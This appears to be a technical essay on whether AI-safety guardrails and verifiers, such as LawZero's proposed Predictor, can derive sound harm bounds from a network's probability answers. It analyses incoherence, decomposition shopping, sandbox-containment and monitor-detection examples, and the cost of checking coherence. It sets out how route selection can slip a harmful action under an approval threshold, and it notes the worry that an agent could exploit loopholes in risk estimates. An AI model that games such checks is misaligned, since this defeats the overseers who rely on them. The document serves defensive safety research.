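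A small gap is also weak evidence of accuracy when comparing different types of model. For example, TabPFN predicted better than the Laplace approximations that were far more coherent. The correlation among language models may arise because more capable models are better at both tasks. If so, forcing a weak model to be consistent would not necessarily make it accurate.

None of these studies tested a trained Scientist AI Predictor. The Predictor would approximate a Bayesian posterior, as TabPFN does, and answer questions about statements, as Potash's language models do. But LawZero also plans to penalise contradictions during training, and none of Potash's models were trained that way, so we can't use these figures to estimate how coherent the Predictor would be.

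## Why a verifier's proof needs a coherent world model

Forecasters can often tolerate answers that disagree by two or three percentage points. But a verifier uses the network's answers as premises in a proof, and a proof from contradictory premises establishes nothing. This argument doesn't apply to every way of building a verifier.

### Valid steps from contradictory answers

To derive a harm bound, a verifier needs only the chain rule, Bayes' rule, the law of total probability and two inequalities. For any events A and B:

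- Union bound: P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B).
- Monotonicity: if A can't happen without B, P(A) is at most P(B).

All five rules hold in every joint distribution (as long as the conditions have positive probability), because an event's probability is the sum of its cells and no cell is negative. In the union bound, for example, the right side double-counts the cells where both events happen, so it can't be smaller than the left side.

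The rules can't produce a useful probability for a particular harm without some starting probabilities, which here are the predictor's answers. The verifier therefore proves only that the probability of harm is at most b in every joint distribution that reproduces these answers. If the answers are coherent, at least one such distribution exists, and the bound holds in it. If they are incoherent, no such distribution exists, so the statement is vacuously true for every value of b and tells us nothing about the probability of harm.

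For example, the four answers about A and B in the discussion of scores were Q(B) = 0.5, Q(A | B) = 0.8, Q(A | not B) = 0.4 and Q(A) = 0.5. The first three give A a probability of 0.6, so the verifier can derive 0.6 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides and multiplying by ten gives 1 = 0. Any harm has a probability of at most 1, so the verifier can conclude that its probability is at most 0, even if the harm has nothing to do with A or B. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees a derivation of this kind whenever no joint distribution satisfies the equations for a set of answers.

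Engineers would notice a proof that 1 = 0, but they could more easily miss an ordinary-looking bound that would have been different if the verifier had combined the same answers another way.

Dalrymple and colleagues described guarantees that hold relative to a world model. If a network's answers are incoherent, no single joint distribution fits them all, so there is no single world model for the proof to use. Coherent answers can still be wrong, in which case the proof is about the wrong distribution, but we can then ask how far that distribution is from the truth.

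### Checking only the answers in a proof

A proof has finitely many steps, so it uses finitely many answers. If those answers are coherent, the bound holds in every joint distribution that reproduces them, even if the network contradicts itself elsewhere. The whole network therefore doesn't need to be coherent. For example, a verifier that uses only Q(B), Q(A | B) and Q(A | not B) can't encounter a contradiction, because those three answers fit a joint distribution whatever their values.

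This also makes checking far easier. Emerson shows that, for two conditionals with no zero probabilities, testing one four-cell condition takes time proportional to the size of the model. The whole model has exponentially many such conditions.

The same problem arises when people combine several proofs. In an earlier example, a network answered questions about three binary variables, two at a time, and its answers implied that each pair was equal with probability 0.2. Suppose that a harm occurs if any two of the variables are equal. Three proofs, each using answers that are coherent on their own, give a bound of 0.2 for each pair, and the union bound then gives a probability of at most 0.6 for the harm. But three variables with only two possible values must include an equal pair, so the harm is certain.

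The same problem arises when a guardrail approves thousands of outputs. In their paper on LawZero's Predictor, Bengio and colleagues point out that outputs that each pass the guardrail could together pose a larger risk. They suggest that designers could establish how the individual risks combine, then divide a total risk budget for a limited period among the outputs. If each output's risk bound comes from a separate proof, adding the bounds is valid only if they all hold in the same distribution, so the set of answers that must be coherent grows with every output.

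Some proofs also need a premise about every state a system could reach. If thirty binary variables describe the state, a premise that the probability of harm is at most 0.001 in every state covers over a billion answers, one for each state.

### Fixing one decomposition

Designers could prevent contradictions by allowing only one way to compute each probability. The verifier would query the network for the probability of each variable given the ones before it in a fixed order, and calculate everything else from those answers. Such answers always define exactly one joint distribution, as they do in a GPT-style model, so the proof is about a distribution that exists.

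But that distribution may not resemble the Bayesian posterior. In our example, A gets a probability of 0.6 if we ask about B first and 0.5 if we ask about A first, but its posterior probability could be 0.3.

We can bound the difference if we know how accurate each step is. The KL divergence from the posterior to the constructed distribution is the sum of the average divergences at each step, where the averages are taken under the posterior. If each of ten steps has an average divergence of 0.01, the total is 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event then differ by at most about 0.22.

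For a rare harm, applying the total divergence to the harm itself gives a tighter limit, but not a reassuring one. Even if a proof correctly shows that the constructed distribution gives the harm a probability of at most 0.1%, the posterior probability could be as high as about 3.7%.

Splitting into cases can also make answers less accurate. When direct and calculated answers differed widely in Potash's test, the calculated ones were usually better for Gemini but worse for Haiku. They were also worse for DeepSeek, mainly because its probabilities for the cases themselves were inaccurate. Their average error was 1.09 in log-odds, compared with 0.75 for the direct answers.

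In LawZero's design, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements separately for each query instead of using a fixed decomposition. Bengio and colleagues expect averaging over these statements to improve coherence. But related queries can still get different statements, so their answers may not fit a single joint distribution.

### Reasoning from error intervals

A verifier can treat the predictor's answers as approximate, taking as its premises that each true value lies in an interval centred on the corresponding answer. If every interval contains the posterior's value, the posterior satisfies all the premises at once, so whatever the verifier validly derives from them is true of the posterior. This holds even if the answers themselves contradict each other.

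In our example, suppose the posterior's values are within 0.05 of all four answers. The direct answer then implies that the probability of A is between 0.45 and 0.55, and splitting into cases gives a range of 0.53 to 0.67. Both ranges are correct, so the probability must be between 0.53 and 0.55. The verifier can safely use the lower of the two upper bounds, which it couldn't do with conflicting exact answers. If we shrink the margins to 0.04, the direct range ends at 0.54 and the range from cases starts at 0.544, so the two don't overlap and at least one interval must be wrong.

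A sound proof about the posterior requires premises that the posterior satisfies. Wide enough intervals around incoherent answers would provide such premises, so the proof doesn't strictly require coherent answers.

The problem is finding out how wide the intervals must be. Comparing a network's answers with each other can show that its intervals are too narrow, but it can't show that they are wide enough, because all the answers may share the same error. The training loss gives upper bounds on the error, but for rare queries these are usually too loose to be useful.

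Bengio and colleagues describe how a guardrail could use such a margin. If the Predictor's answer is below 0.008 and within 0.002 of the posterior probability, then the posterior probability is below 0.01. They argue that more computation shrinks the margin, but leave measuring it to future work. Their guarantee covers most queries, weighted by how often they occur in deployment, but not all. They caution that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries.

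A verifier makes this worse in two ways. First, a proof may use many answers, and all of their intervals must be right. If each interval has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among 200 answers can be as high as 20%. Second, a verifier that searches for the lowest bound favours answers that underestimate harm, so the answers it uses aren't typical. The margin must also be small compared with the harm, since a direct answer with a margin of 0.01 can't support a harm bound below 0.01.

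The Predictor itself might help to set the margins. Bengio and colleagues point out that "the posterior probability of y given x is below 0.01" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false, so the Predictor can estimate the probability that it is true. An uncertain answer would be a reason to widen the interval. But the answer comes from the same Predictor and may be wrong on the same queries. Bengio and colleagues also suggest, as future work, building an explicit estimator of the error in the risk estimates.

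### A bound on harm under the true theory

A sound proof about the posterior can still understate the real risk. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 0.9 and gives an action a 1% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior probability of 0.1 and gives it a 90% chance. The probability of harm averaged over both theories is 9.9%, but if the rival is true, the real risk is about nine times higher.

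In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is. The simplest bound uses a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. In the example, the product is 0.09 for the rival and 0.009 for the other theory, so the rival is the cautious theory and the bound is 90%.

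This bound works once the true theory has a higher posterior probability than any other. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Each observation multiplies the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's by the ratio of the probabilities the two theories assigned to that observation. The logarithm of this factor is, on average, the KL divergence from the true theory to the rival, which is positive whenever they differ. If a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 60%, the divergence is about 0.0204 per toss. After 500 tosses, the logarithm of the posterior ratio has grown by about 10.2 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the ratio by about 27,000. If the true theory has a positive prior, its posterior approaches 1 and so eventually exceeds every rival's.

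The cautious theory's harm probability is then at least as high as the true theory's, because its posterior is no larger and the product of its posterior and harm probability is at least as large. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. When they aren't independent, the true theory might never become the most probable one. Bengio and colleagues instead bound how far the true theory's posterior can fall, by tracking 1 divided by that posterior. Suppose the true theory gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, a rival gives it 80%, and both theories have a prior of 0.5. The tracked number starts at 2. After heads, the true theory's posterior is 0.385 and the number is 2.6. After tails, the posterior is 0.714 and the number is 1.4. Heads and tails are equally likely under the true theory, so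 the average is still 2.

By Ville's inequality, a number that never rises on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For a prior of 1% and a δ of 5%, that floor is 0.05%.

The verifier can now make a shortlist by ranking the theories by posterior and keeping each one that has at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the shortlist at every moment. The highest harm probability on the shortlist is then a valid bound.

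All of this requires the true theory to have a positive prior. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only two theories with positive priors put the probability of heads at 60% and 40% respectively. The posterior will then swing forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. To choose α, we also need a lower limit on the true theory's prior, which we have to assume because we don't know which theory is true.

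Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a game where an agent chooses among ten actions and "dies" if a reward exceeds a threshold. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average rewards, which gives 1,024 theories, all with equal priors. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. The agent died often when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. Large values of α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

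### When a network estimates the posterior

With 1,024 theories, a computer can apply Bayes' rule to each one. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior. They list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem, and ask how to correct for them conservatively and how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimates.

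The coin example shows how an error can undermine the guarantee. Suppose that after heads a network gives the true theory a posterior of 0.30 instead of 0.385. The tracked number then rises to 3.33 instead of 2.6, so its average after one toss is 2.37, up from 2. Because the average rises, Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the probability that the true theory drops off the shortlist may exceed δ.

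Error intervals could restore the guarantee here too. If every estimated posterior is within a factor of two of the exact one, the true theory's estimate is at least half the lower bound on its exact posterior, and the estimates sum to at most 2. Dividing α by four therefore keeps the true theory on the shortlist with the same probability. But the factor of two must hold for every theory at every moment, including the true theory when its posterior is lowest, and the harm probabilities need their own error margins. Bengio and colleagues don't give a method for computing such margins, and neither does the later paper on the Predictor.

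## Harm bounds that change with the decomposition

A verifier without reliable error margins for the network's answers can only treat those answers as exact. The harm bound it reports may then depend on how it splits the problem into cases.

Suppose an AI agent asks to run a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the program away from other systems. H is the event that the program damages an outside system, and the agent may run it only if the probability of H is at most 1%. The verifier can ask the network about H directly or split on one of two other events. C is a containment failure, in which the program gets out of the sandbox. M is detection, which means that the monitoring software would spot a harmful program in time. All the answers assume that the agent runs the program, and the numbers are invented:

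- Q(H) = 0.004.
- Q(C) = 0.02, Q(H | C) = 0.5 and Q(H | not C) = 0.002.
- Q(M) = 0.9, Q(H | M) = 0.001 and Q(H | not M) = 0.07.

| Route | Calculation | Probability of H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | none | 0.004 | Approve |
| Split on C | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.002 | 0.01196 | Refuse |
| Split on M | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.07 | 0.0079 | Approve |

Both splits apply the law of total probability correctly, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would accept any of the three results, even though the answers are incoherent. The probability that containment fails and harm follows is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. That is only one of the ways H can happen, so any joint distribution that fits the answers about C must give H a probability of at least 0.01, but the direct answer is 0.004.

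We can calculate how large the errors must be, as with the earlier examples. Suppose each of the four answers in the direct route and the split on C is within a factor r of the posterior's value. The direct answer then allows a probability of at most 0.004r. The split on C allows its lowest probability when all three of its answers are too high by the factor r:

(0.02/r) × (0.5/r) + (1 − 0.02/r) × (0.002/r) = 0.00996/r² + 0.002/r.

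The two figures meet when r is about 1.48, so at least one of the four answers is off by that factor or more.

The decision still depends on how the error is divided among the four answers. If all four are off by a factor of 1.48 in the directions that reconcile them, the probability of H is 0.59% and the action is within the limit. If the answers about C are exactly right, the probability is 1.2% and the direct answer is too low by a factor of three.

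### When the applicant chooses the route

A company that wants approval for the action could submit the direct answer and leave out the split on C. An engineer can do the same thing without intending to deceive, by trying other decompositions after a proof fails until one succeeds.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 2%, twice the limit, and each route multiplies it by a random error whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. About two thirds of the estimates are then within a factor of 1.65 of the 2%. A single route chosen beforehand gives an estimate below the 1% limit only 8% of the time. If the applicant tries ten routes with independent errors and submits the lowest estimate, the action passes 58% of the time. With twenty routes, it passes 82% of the time. Real routes share some of their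 answers, so their errors are correlated and extra routes help the applicant less, but an applicant who can split on any statement in natural language has far more than twenty routes to try.

In their paper on LawZero's Predictor, Bengio and colleagues require the surrounding software to choose among candidate outputs by explicit, audited criteria. This would prevent a hidden preference for convenient answers, but an audited criterion can still select for errors. When several predictions would each come true if released, as with some forecasts of market prices, they allow the software to choose the one with the lowest estimated probability of harm. The more candidates there are, the more likely the chosen one has a low estimate because the network underestimated its harm.

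### Longer chains leave more room for error

Routes with more steps also have more room for error. Suppose a harm requires k things to happen in sequence, and the verifier estimates its probability by multiplying the network's answers for k conditional probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_k. Each answer is q_i = p_i × e^(d_i), where the error d_i is between −ε and ε. The product of the answers is then the true product times e^(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k). The exponent is between −kε and kε, so the estimate is within a factor e^(kε) of the truth. With 20 steps and an ε of 0.1, that factor is e², or about 7.4, even though each answer is off by at most about 10%.

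For example, an attack with 20 steps that each succeed with probability 0.8 has a 1.15% chance of succeeding overall, which is above the limit. If the network answers 0.724 at every step, the estimate is 0.16%. To guarantee that a product of 20 factors is within a factor of two, every factor must be accurate to about 3.5%. (Adding up several cases doesn't make this worse, because if every term in a sum is within a given factor, so is the total.)

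The factor of 7.4 is a worst case, in which every error has the maximum size and the same direction. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in the range, they mostly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.3. But the errors may not be independent, because a single network makes all the predictions, and if it underestimates attackers at one step, it may well do so at the next.

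### Fixing the route in advance

A regulator or developer could specify the decomposition before anyone queries the network, to stop applicants from choosing one after seeing the results. This also prevents contradictions between decompositions.

It is hard to know which route to specify. In our example, two of the three rules would approve the action. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* found that the better route can depend on the network. It compared two systems that classify requests, Jev and Laya, on the 150 labels of CLINC150. Each system chose a label directly, and then chose again with the labels split into ten broad categories, multiplying the probability of each category by the probability of the label within it. Splitting the labels lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. It also lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on two other datasets.

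Testing each network and always using the route that performs best would help, but which route is best depends on how performance is measured. On MASSIVE, another dataset of requests, splitting raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points but also raised its average calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124. A guardrail compares probabilities with a threshold, so calibration may matter more than picking the right label. Both systems were classifying ordinary requests, and it is unknown how often the better route changes for rare harms.

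### Averaging the routes

The average of the three estimates is 0.0080, so this policy would approve the action. Averaging works very well if the errors are independent. In the model with ten routes and a posterior probability of 2%, the average of the logarithms has a standard deviation of 0.16, and the chance that the resulting estimate is below 1% is less than one in 100,000.

However, averaging doesn't cancel errors that all the routes share, and routes through the same network are likely to share some. The average also depends on which routes are included, so an applicant can lower it by adding more routes like the direct one. Averaging doesn't remove the contradiction either, because the average of 0.0080 is still below the 0.01 that the answers about C require.

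Averaging with LawZero's Explainer carries an extra risk for rare events, because the system samples the truth values of intermediate statements such as C. If it samples 20 times whether containment fails, there is a 67% chance that no sample contains a failure, which gives an estimate of 0.002, well within the limit. If one sample contains a failure, the estimate is 0.027, well above the limit. Even with 100 samples, there is a 13% chance that none contains a failure. With only a few statements, the system could avoid this problem by calculating every case and weighting it by its probability, as in the table.

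### Taking the highest estimate

A cautious verifier could calculate several estimates, use the highest (0.01196 here), and refuse the action. Trying more routes cannot lower the result, so an applicant gains nothing by searching for a favourable one. The applicant could still leave out unfavourable routes, so someone else would have to choose which routes to include.

Taking the maximum over the three routes resembles the earlier bound, which took the highest harm probability on a shortlist of theories. Bengio and colleagues could prove that bound because the true theory is very probably on the shortlist, but no route is guaranteed to give the posterior probability of harm. Suppose the posterior probability of containment failure is 0.03, with a 0.6 chance of harm if it happens and 0.003 if it doesn't. The posterior probability of harm is then 2.1%. All three routes give a lower value, so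 their maximum is also an underestimate.

Using the maximum can also be too cautious. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.5% and the errors follow the same model as before, the estimate from one route exceeds the limit 8% of the time, but the highest of ten estimates exceeds it 58% of the time. A verifier that kept adding routes would eventually refuse nearly everything.

Taking a maximum over theories has a similar drawback. In the ten-action game described earlier, Bengio and colleagues also tested a guardrail that averaged the harm probability over the posterior. It performed about as well as the shortlist guardrail did at intermediate values of α. Depending on the settings, the shortlist led to more deaths and less reward than averaging, or the opposite.

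### Searching every joint distribution within tolerances

A verifier can also use all seven answers at once. Its designers state how far each answer may be from the posterior's value. A linear program then finds the highest probability of H in any joint distribution that satisfies all these tolerances. As in the earlier coherence test, the unknowns are the eight cells of the joint distribution over H, C and M. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) credits this formulation to Nilsson in 1986. *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities* (2013) explains that two linear programs give the exact lower and upper bounds that follow from the stated ranges.

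The calculation adds no assumptions, such as independence between containment and detection. Statisticians call such bounds the natural extension, which *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) defines as the most conservative coherent bounds that are consistent with the given ones.

We can find the result by hand here because C and M are connected only through H, so any table for C and H fits together with any table for M and H that gives H the same probability. The direct answer, the split on C and the split on M each allow a range of probabilities for H, and the linear program's range is where all three overlap. If every answer is within a factor of 1.5, the direct answer allows 0.0027 to 0.0060, the split on C allows 0.0058 to 0.0229, and the split on M allows 0.0037 to 0.0170. The overlap is 0.0058 to 0.0060, so the verifier approves the action.

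| Tolerance | Possible probability of H | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.4 for every answer | none | Refuse |
| Factor of 1.5 for every answer | 0.0058 to 0.0060 | Approve |
| Factor of 2 for every answer | 0.0035 to 0.0080 | Approve |
| Factor of 3 for every answer | 0.0018 to 0.0120 | Refuse |
| Factor of 5 for the direct answer, 1.2 for the others | 0.0086 to 0.0111 | Refuse |

No joint distribution fits with a factor of 1.4, so at least one tolerance is too narrow. The verifier has to treat this as a refusal, because contradictory premises would let it prove any bound.

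If the tolerances are right, this is the best of the four policies. It uses every answer, the posterior is one of the distributions it searches, and its bound is never higher than the one from any single route with the same tolerances. But when the tolerances are equal, the lowest estimate tends to determine the upper bound, so the linear program can approve an action that the maximum over routes would refuse. In the second row, the limit of 0.0060 comes entirely from the direct answer. If that answer is too low by a factor of five, the verifier approves an action with a 2% chance of harm. Adding an answer with too narrow a tolerance can lower the bound further, so applicants again have a reason to choose which answers to include.

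The table applies each tolerance factor to both an event and its opposite. Otherwise, raising Q(M) from 0.9 to 0.95 would count as a change of only 6%, even though it halves the probability that the monitor misses a harmful program.

Answers about single events are often easier to check, but treating them as exact moves the whole correction onto the conditional answers. If we keep Q(H) at 0.004 and Q(C) at 0.02, at least one of the conditional answers about C must be off by a factor of about three. Wu and colleagues kept TabPFN's direct answers fixed in this way and fitted joint distributions to its conditional answers in one direction, such as X given Y. A better fit in that direction did not always mean a better fit for Y given X. A verifier that needs both the chance of harm given a containment failure and the chance that a containment failure caused an observed harm should therefore set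 a tolerance for each.

Even with few variables, the resulting bounds are hard to explain in terms of the original information, according to *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities*, although standard software does list which constraints keep a bound from going lower. A second difficulty arises when the harm probability is conditional on some evidence, because the quantity to maximise is then a ratio. *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* (2013) explains how to turn this back into a linear program, provided the lowest possible probability of the evidence is above zero.

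### The guardrail's log-odds threshold

LawZero's proposed guardrail blocks any release that would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, instead of using a fixed limit on the probability of harm, such as 1%. Each decision therefore needs two harm estimates, and each estimate can depend on the decomposition used to compute it.

Suppose the output is the approval to run the program, and the earlier figures describe what happens if the system releases it. If the system withholds it, the agent goes on with other work, and the direct answer for harm is 0.003. Splitting on C, with a containment failure probability of 0.01 and the same two conditional answers, gives 0.00698. The table shows the change in log-odds for each combination of routes.

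| | Withhold: direct, 0.003 | Withhold: split on C, 0.00698 |
|---|---|---|
| Release: direct, 0.004 | +0.29 | −0.56 |
| Release: split on C, 0.01196 | +1.39 | +0.54 |

With an α of 0.4, the guardrail releases the output if it asks both questions directly, but withholds it if it splits both on C. Using a different route for each estimate gives more extreme results. In one combination, releasing the output appears to reduce the risk, only because the split on C gives higher estimates than the direct question. Using the same route for both estimates lets some of the errors cancel. LawZero's Explainer could mix routes this way unless designers made it reuse the same statements for both estimates.

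The policy of taking the highest estimate also has to change. Overestimating the harm from withholding makes releasing look safer, so the cautious choice is the highest estimate for releasing and the lowest for withholding. With those estimates, the log-odds of harm rise by 1.39. For the linear program, we maximise the probability of harm from releasing and minimise the probability of harm from withholding. With a factor of 1.5 for every answer, the first is at most 0.0060 and the second is at least 0.0035, so the log-odds rise by at most 0.53. The guardrail would withhold the output under both policies.

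To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε, and any above 1−ε with 1−ε. If ε is 0.001, a release that raises the probability of harm from 0.00001 to 0.0009 is treated as leaving the risk unchanged, although it makes harm 90 times more likely. So ε must be well below any level of risk that matters.

They also say designers should choose α conservatively to allow for estimation error. For small probabilities, the change in log-odds is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates, so if each estimate can be off by a factor f, the change can be off by about 2 ln f. That is 0.78 for the factor of 1.48 in the containment example. To be sure that the posterior's log-odds rise by less than 0.4, the guardrail could release only outputs that appear to lower them by at least 0.38. No setting of α achieves this, because α can't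 be negative.

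## The cost of checking coherence

If a network's answers were coherent, every valid decomposition would give the same probability of harm, and applicants would gain nothing by choosing one decomposition over another. A developer might therefore want to check the whole network once, before deployment. No fast method can do this for every network unless a central conjecture that most computer scientists accept is false. Random tests take less computation but miss rare contradictions. Checking only the answers that one proof uses is often feasible.

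### Networks as circuits

The loop tests described earlier start from complete tables of conditionals, but a network computes each entry only when queried. If X and Y are 30-bit strings, each table would have about a billion billion entries. Emerson studied how hard it is to check coherence given only the program that computes the entries.

He modelled the program as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that takes the bits of x and y and returns a numerator and a denominator. The circuit's size also limits how many binary digits any intermediate number can have. Without that limit, a circuit could start from 2 and square it 100 times, which gives a number with more than 2^100 binary digits. With an added operation that picks the larger of two numbers, these circuits can simulate neural networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative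 values with zero) to any chosen precision, so the results cover ordinary networks.

### When every probability is positive

If none of the answers is zero, they are coherent exactly when every four-point condition holds. A single violation therefore proves them incoherent, and anyone who knows the two values of X and two values of Y involved can confirm it with eight queries. Computer scientists call such short, easily checked evidence a certificate.

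Emerson proves that deciding coherence in this case is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a certificate. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Finding the certificate is the hard part. With 30 bits for each variable, there are about 10^18 independent conditions. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need 37 years, and with 50 bits it would need about 40 trillion years.

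A clever search might not have to try every condition, so these numbers don't prove that the problem is hard. Emerson's proof shows that a fast coherence checker could also recognise tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true whatever truth values their variables take. This is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Given a formula with n variables, let X and Y be strings of n bits, so that each has N = 2^n possible values and each x is one assignment of truth values. Then define the answers as follows:

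- Given any y, every x has probability 1/N.
- Given an x that makes the formula true, every y has probability 1/N.
- Given an x that makes the formula false, y = x has probability 2/(N+1) and every other y has probability 1/(N+1).

A small circuit can compute all of these. If the formula is a tautology, the third case never arises, and the answers fit the joint distribution in which all pairs are equally likely.

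If the formula is false for some x, the answers conflict. For example, "a or b" is false for only one of its four assignments, 00. We apply the four-point condition to the values 00 and 01 of both variables. The answers for X given Y are all 1/4, so they cancel. That leaves the answers for Y given X, written P(y|x). One side is P(01|00) × P(00|01) = 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, and the other is P(01|01) × P(00|00) = 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10. The answers are therefore coherent exactly when the formula is a tautology. A formula with 100 variables may be false for only one of its about 10^30 assignments, and a reliable checker would have to detect that one.

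Ignoring small contradictions doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose we keep P(x|y) at 1/N but make Y a single bit, with P(Y=1|x) equal to 0.5 if x makes the formula true and 0.9 if it doesn't. Since P(x|y) is the same for both values of Y, the variables are independent in any joint distribution that fits, so P(Y=1|x) can't depend on x. Once we have found one assignment that makes the formula true, the answers are coherent only if every other assignment also makes it true. Any contradiction is now a difference of 0.4, but it may still occur at a single x.

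This is a worst case, and showing that an existing network is incoherent usually takes very few queries. The masked language models that Sana and colleagues tested had large average gaps on just 300 random rectangles. Ruling out contradictions in a network that has passed every test so far is harder.

### Zeros and long loops

When some answers are zero, a contradiction may show up only around a long loop of cells. Emerson proves that checking coherence is then PSPACE-complete under both the weak and the strong definitions of compatibility. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe that some of these problems are much harder than any in co-NP.

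A checker needs only moderate memory because it can walk around a loop while storing just the starting cell, the current cell and the product of the ratios so far. If the product gets too long to store, the checker can track one prime factor at a time. But the walk may take exponentially many steps. Emerson constructs patterns of zeros in which two 30-bit variables have roughly 65,000 independent loops, each about 65,000 steps long, that don't split into four-cell loops.

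Emerson's proof of hardness uses a maze with exponentially many rooms, in which a small circuit computes which rooms have a door between them. Deciding whether any path leads from room s to room t is PSPACE-complete. Emerson turns the maze into a set of answers whose nonzero cells follow the doors, and makes two copies. He adds answers to the first copy that require s and t to be equally probable, and answers to the second that require one room to be twice as probable as the other. If a path connects s and t, the answers along it fix the ratio of their probabilities, so at least one copy contains a contradiction. If there is no path, both copies are coherent. A coherence checker could therefore decide whether a path exists by checking both copies.

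The shortest path may pass through exponentially many rooms, so writing down the loop that contains the contradiction could take exponential time. As far as anyone knows, these contradictions have no short certificate.

### Joint distributions too large to write down

A developer could try to prove coherence by publishing the joint distribution behind the answers, but that distribution may be impractically large. In one of Emerson's examples, every answer is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If X and Y have one bit each, the cells (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) have probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. With more bits, the sequence continues through (1,2), (2,2) and so on, each cell half as probable as the one before. With 30 bits each, the last cell's probability has a denominator of more than two billion binary digits.

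Even if every joint probability is short enough to write down, there may be no compact circuit that computes them all. Emerson shows this by comparing two problems:

- Deciding whether the answers fit a joint distribution with short probabilities is PSPACE-complete.
- Deciding whether they fit one that a compact circuit computes is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most experts believe is smaller. One can guess the circuit and then check that it matches the answers everywhere.

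If every joint distribution with short probabilities had a compact circuit, the two problems would be the same, and Σ₂ᵖ would equal PSPACE. So if the two classes differ, some compact circuits give coherent answers whose joint distribution has no compact circuit. This also limits what designers can achieve by starting from a compact joint distribution. Even when a compact joint distribution exists, one must still check that it agrees with the network at exponentially many points.

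### Random tests

Testers can instead draw checks at random and estimate how often they fail. If a share f of all possible checks fail, the chance that n independent random checks all pass is (1−f)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, testers need 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If one check in a million fails, they need about three million.

In Potash's test, 16 of DeepSeek's 130 gaps were above 0.5 in log-odds, although its median gap was only 0.013. For GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the 130 were that large. At those rates, finding at least one such gap with 95% probability would take 23 random checks for DeepSeek and 194 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

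Three million four-point checks take 24 million queries, which a small network could answer within hours. Language models that reason before answering cost far more to query. Potash spent about $4 on 1,590 prompts to GPT and about $70 on the same prompts to Grok 4.7. Comparing a direct answer with a split into two cases takes five prompts, so three million comparisons would cost about $37,000 with GPT and $660,000 with Grok.

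Small audits can easily miss sparse errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer who checks five at random. The reviewer misses both false claims 76% of the time, and would have to check 31 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Which identity is tested matters too. Potash also checked whether each model's probabilities for all the possible cases summed to 1, and the median deviation was at most 0.02 for every model. A tester who ran only this check would have missed most of the contradictions that appeared when the models had to reason through an unobserved fact.

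Averaging the answers before checking them can hide contradictions completely. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) gives an example with four equally common cases. A predictor's answers for an event and its opposite are 0 and 1/2 in the first case, 1 and 1/2 in the second, 0 and 3/4 in the third, and 1 and 1/4 in the fourth. No pair sums to 1, but both answers average 1/2, so the averages are coherent.

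### Rare queries and predictable tests

A random test measures the failure rate only for the distribution the tester samples from. Suppose emergencies make up one in 10,000 queries, and half of the checks on emergencies fail. The overall failure rate is then one in 20,000, so a tester who samples from ordinary queries needs about 60,000 checks to find a failure with 95% probability. A tester who samples only from emergencies needs five. But testers can target only the emergencies that someone has thought of, and a verifier that searches for favourable answers may rely on queries that no tester would have drawn.

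The calculation also assumes that the developer can't predict the checks. If the developer knows the checks beforehand, they can train the network until it passes, and 299 passes then provide almost no evidence about other queries. Testers should therefore draw the checks after training ends. A network might still answer differently when a question's wording is typical of tests, which requires no memory of earlier queries.

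### Whether a developer can help the checker

Situational Intelligence's *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026), a short notice about new research, raises the question of whether a checker can verify in polynomial time that a predictor's answers to many conditional queries are self-consistent. (Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) It connects the question to AI safety proposals that rely on honest predictions of unwanted events. Emerson's results imply that no polynomial-time method can decide exact coherence for every compact network, unless P = NP. A polynomial-time method would therefore have to restrict the predictor or the queries, leave some contradictions undetected, or give the checker outside help.

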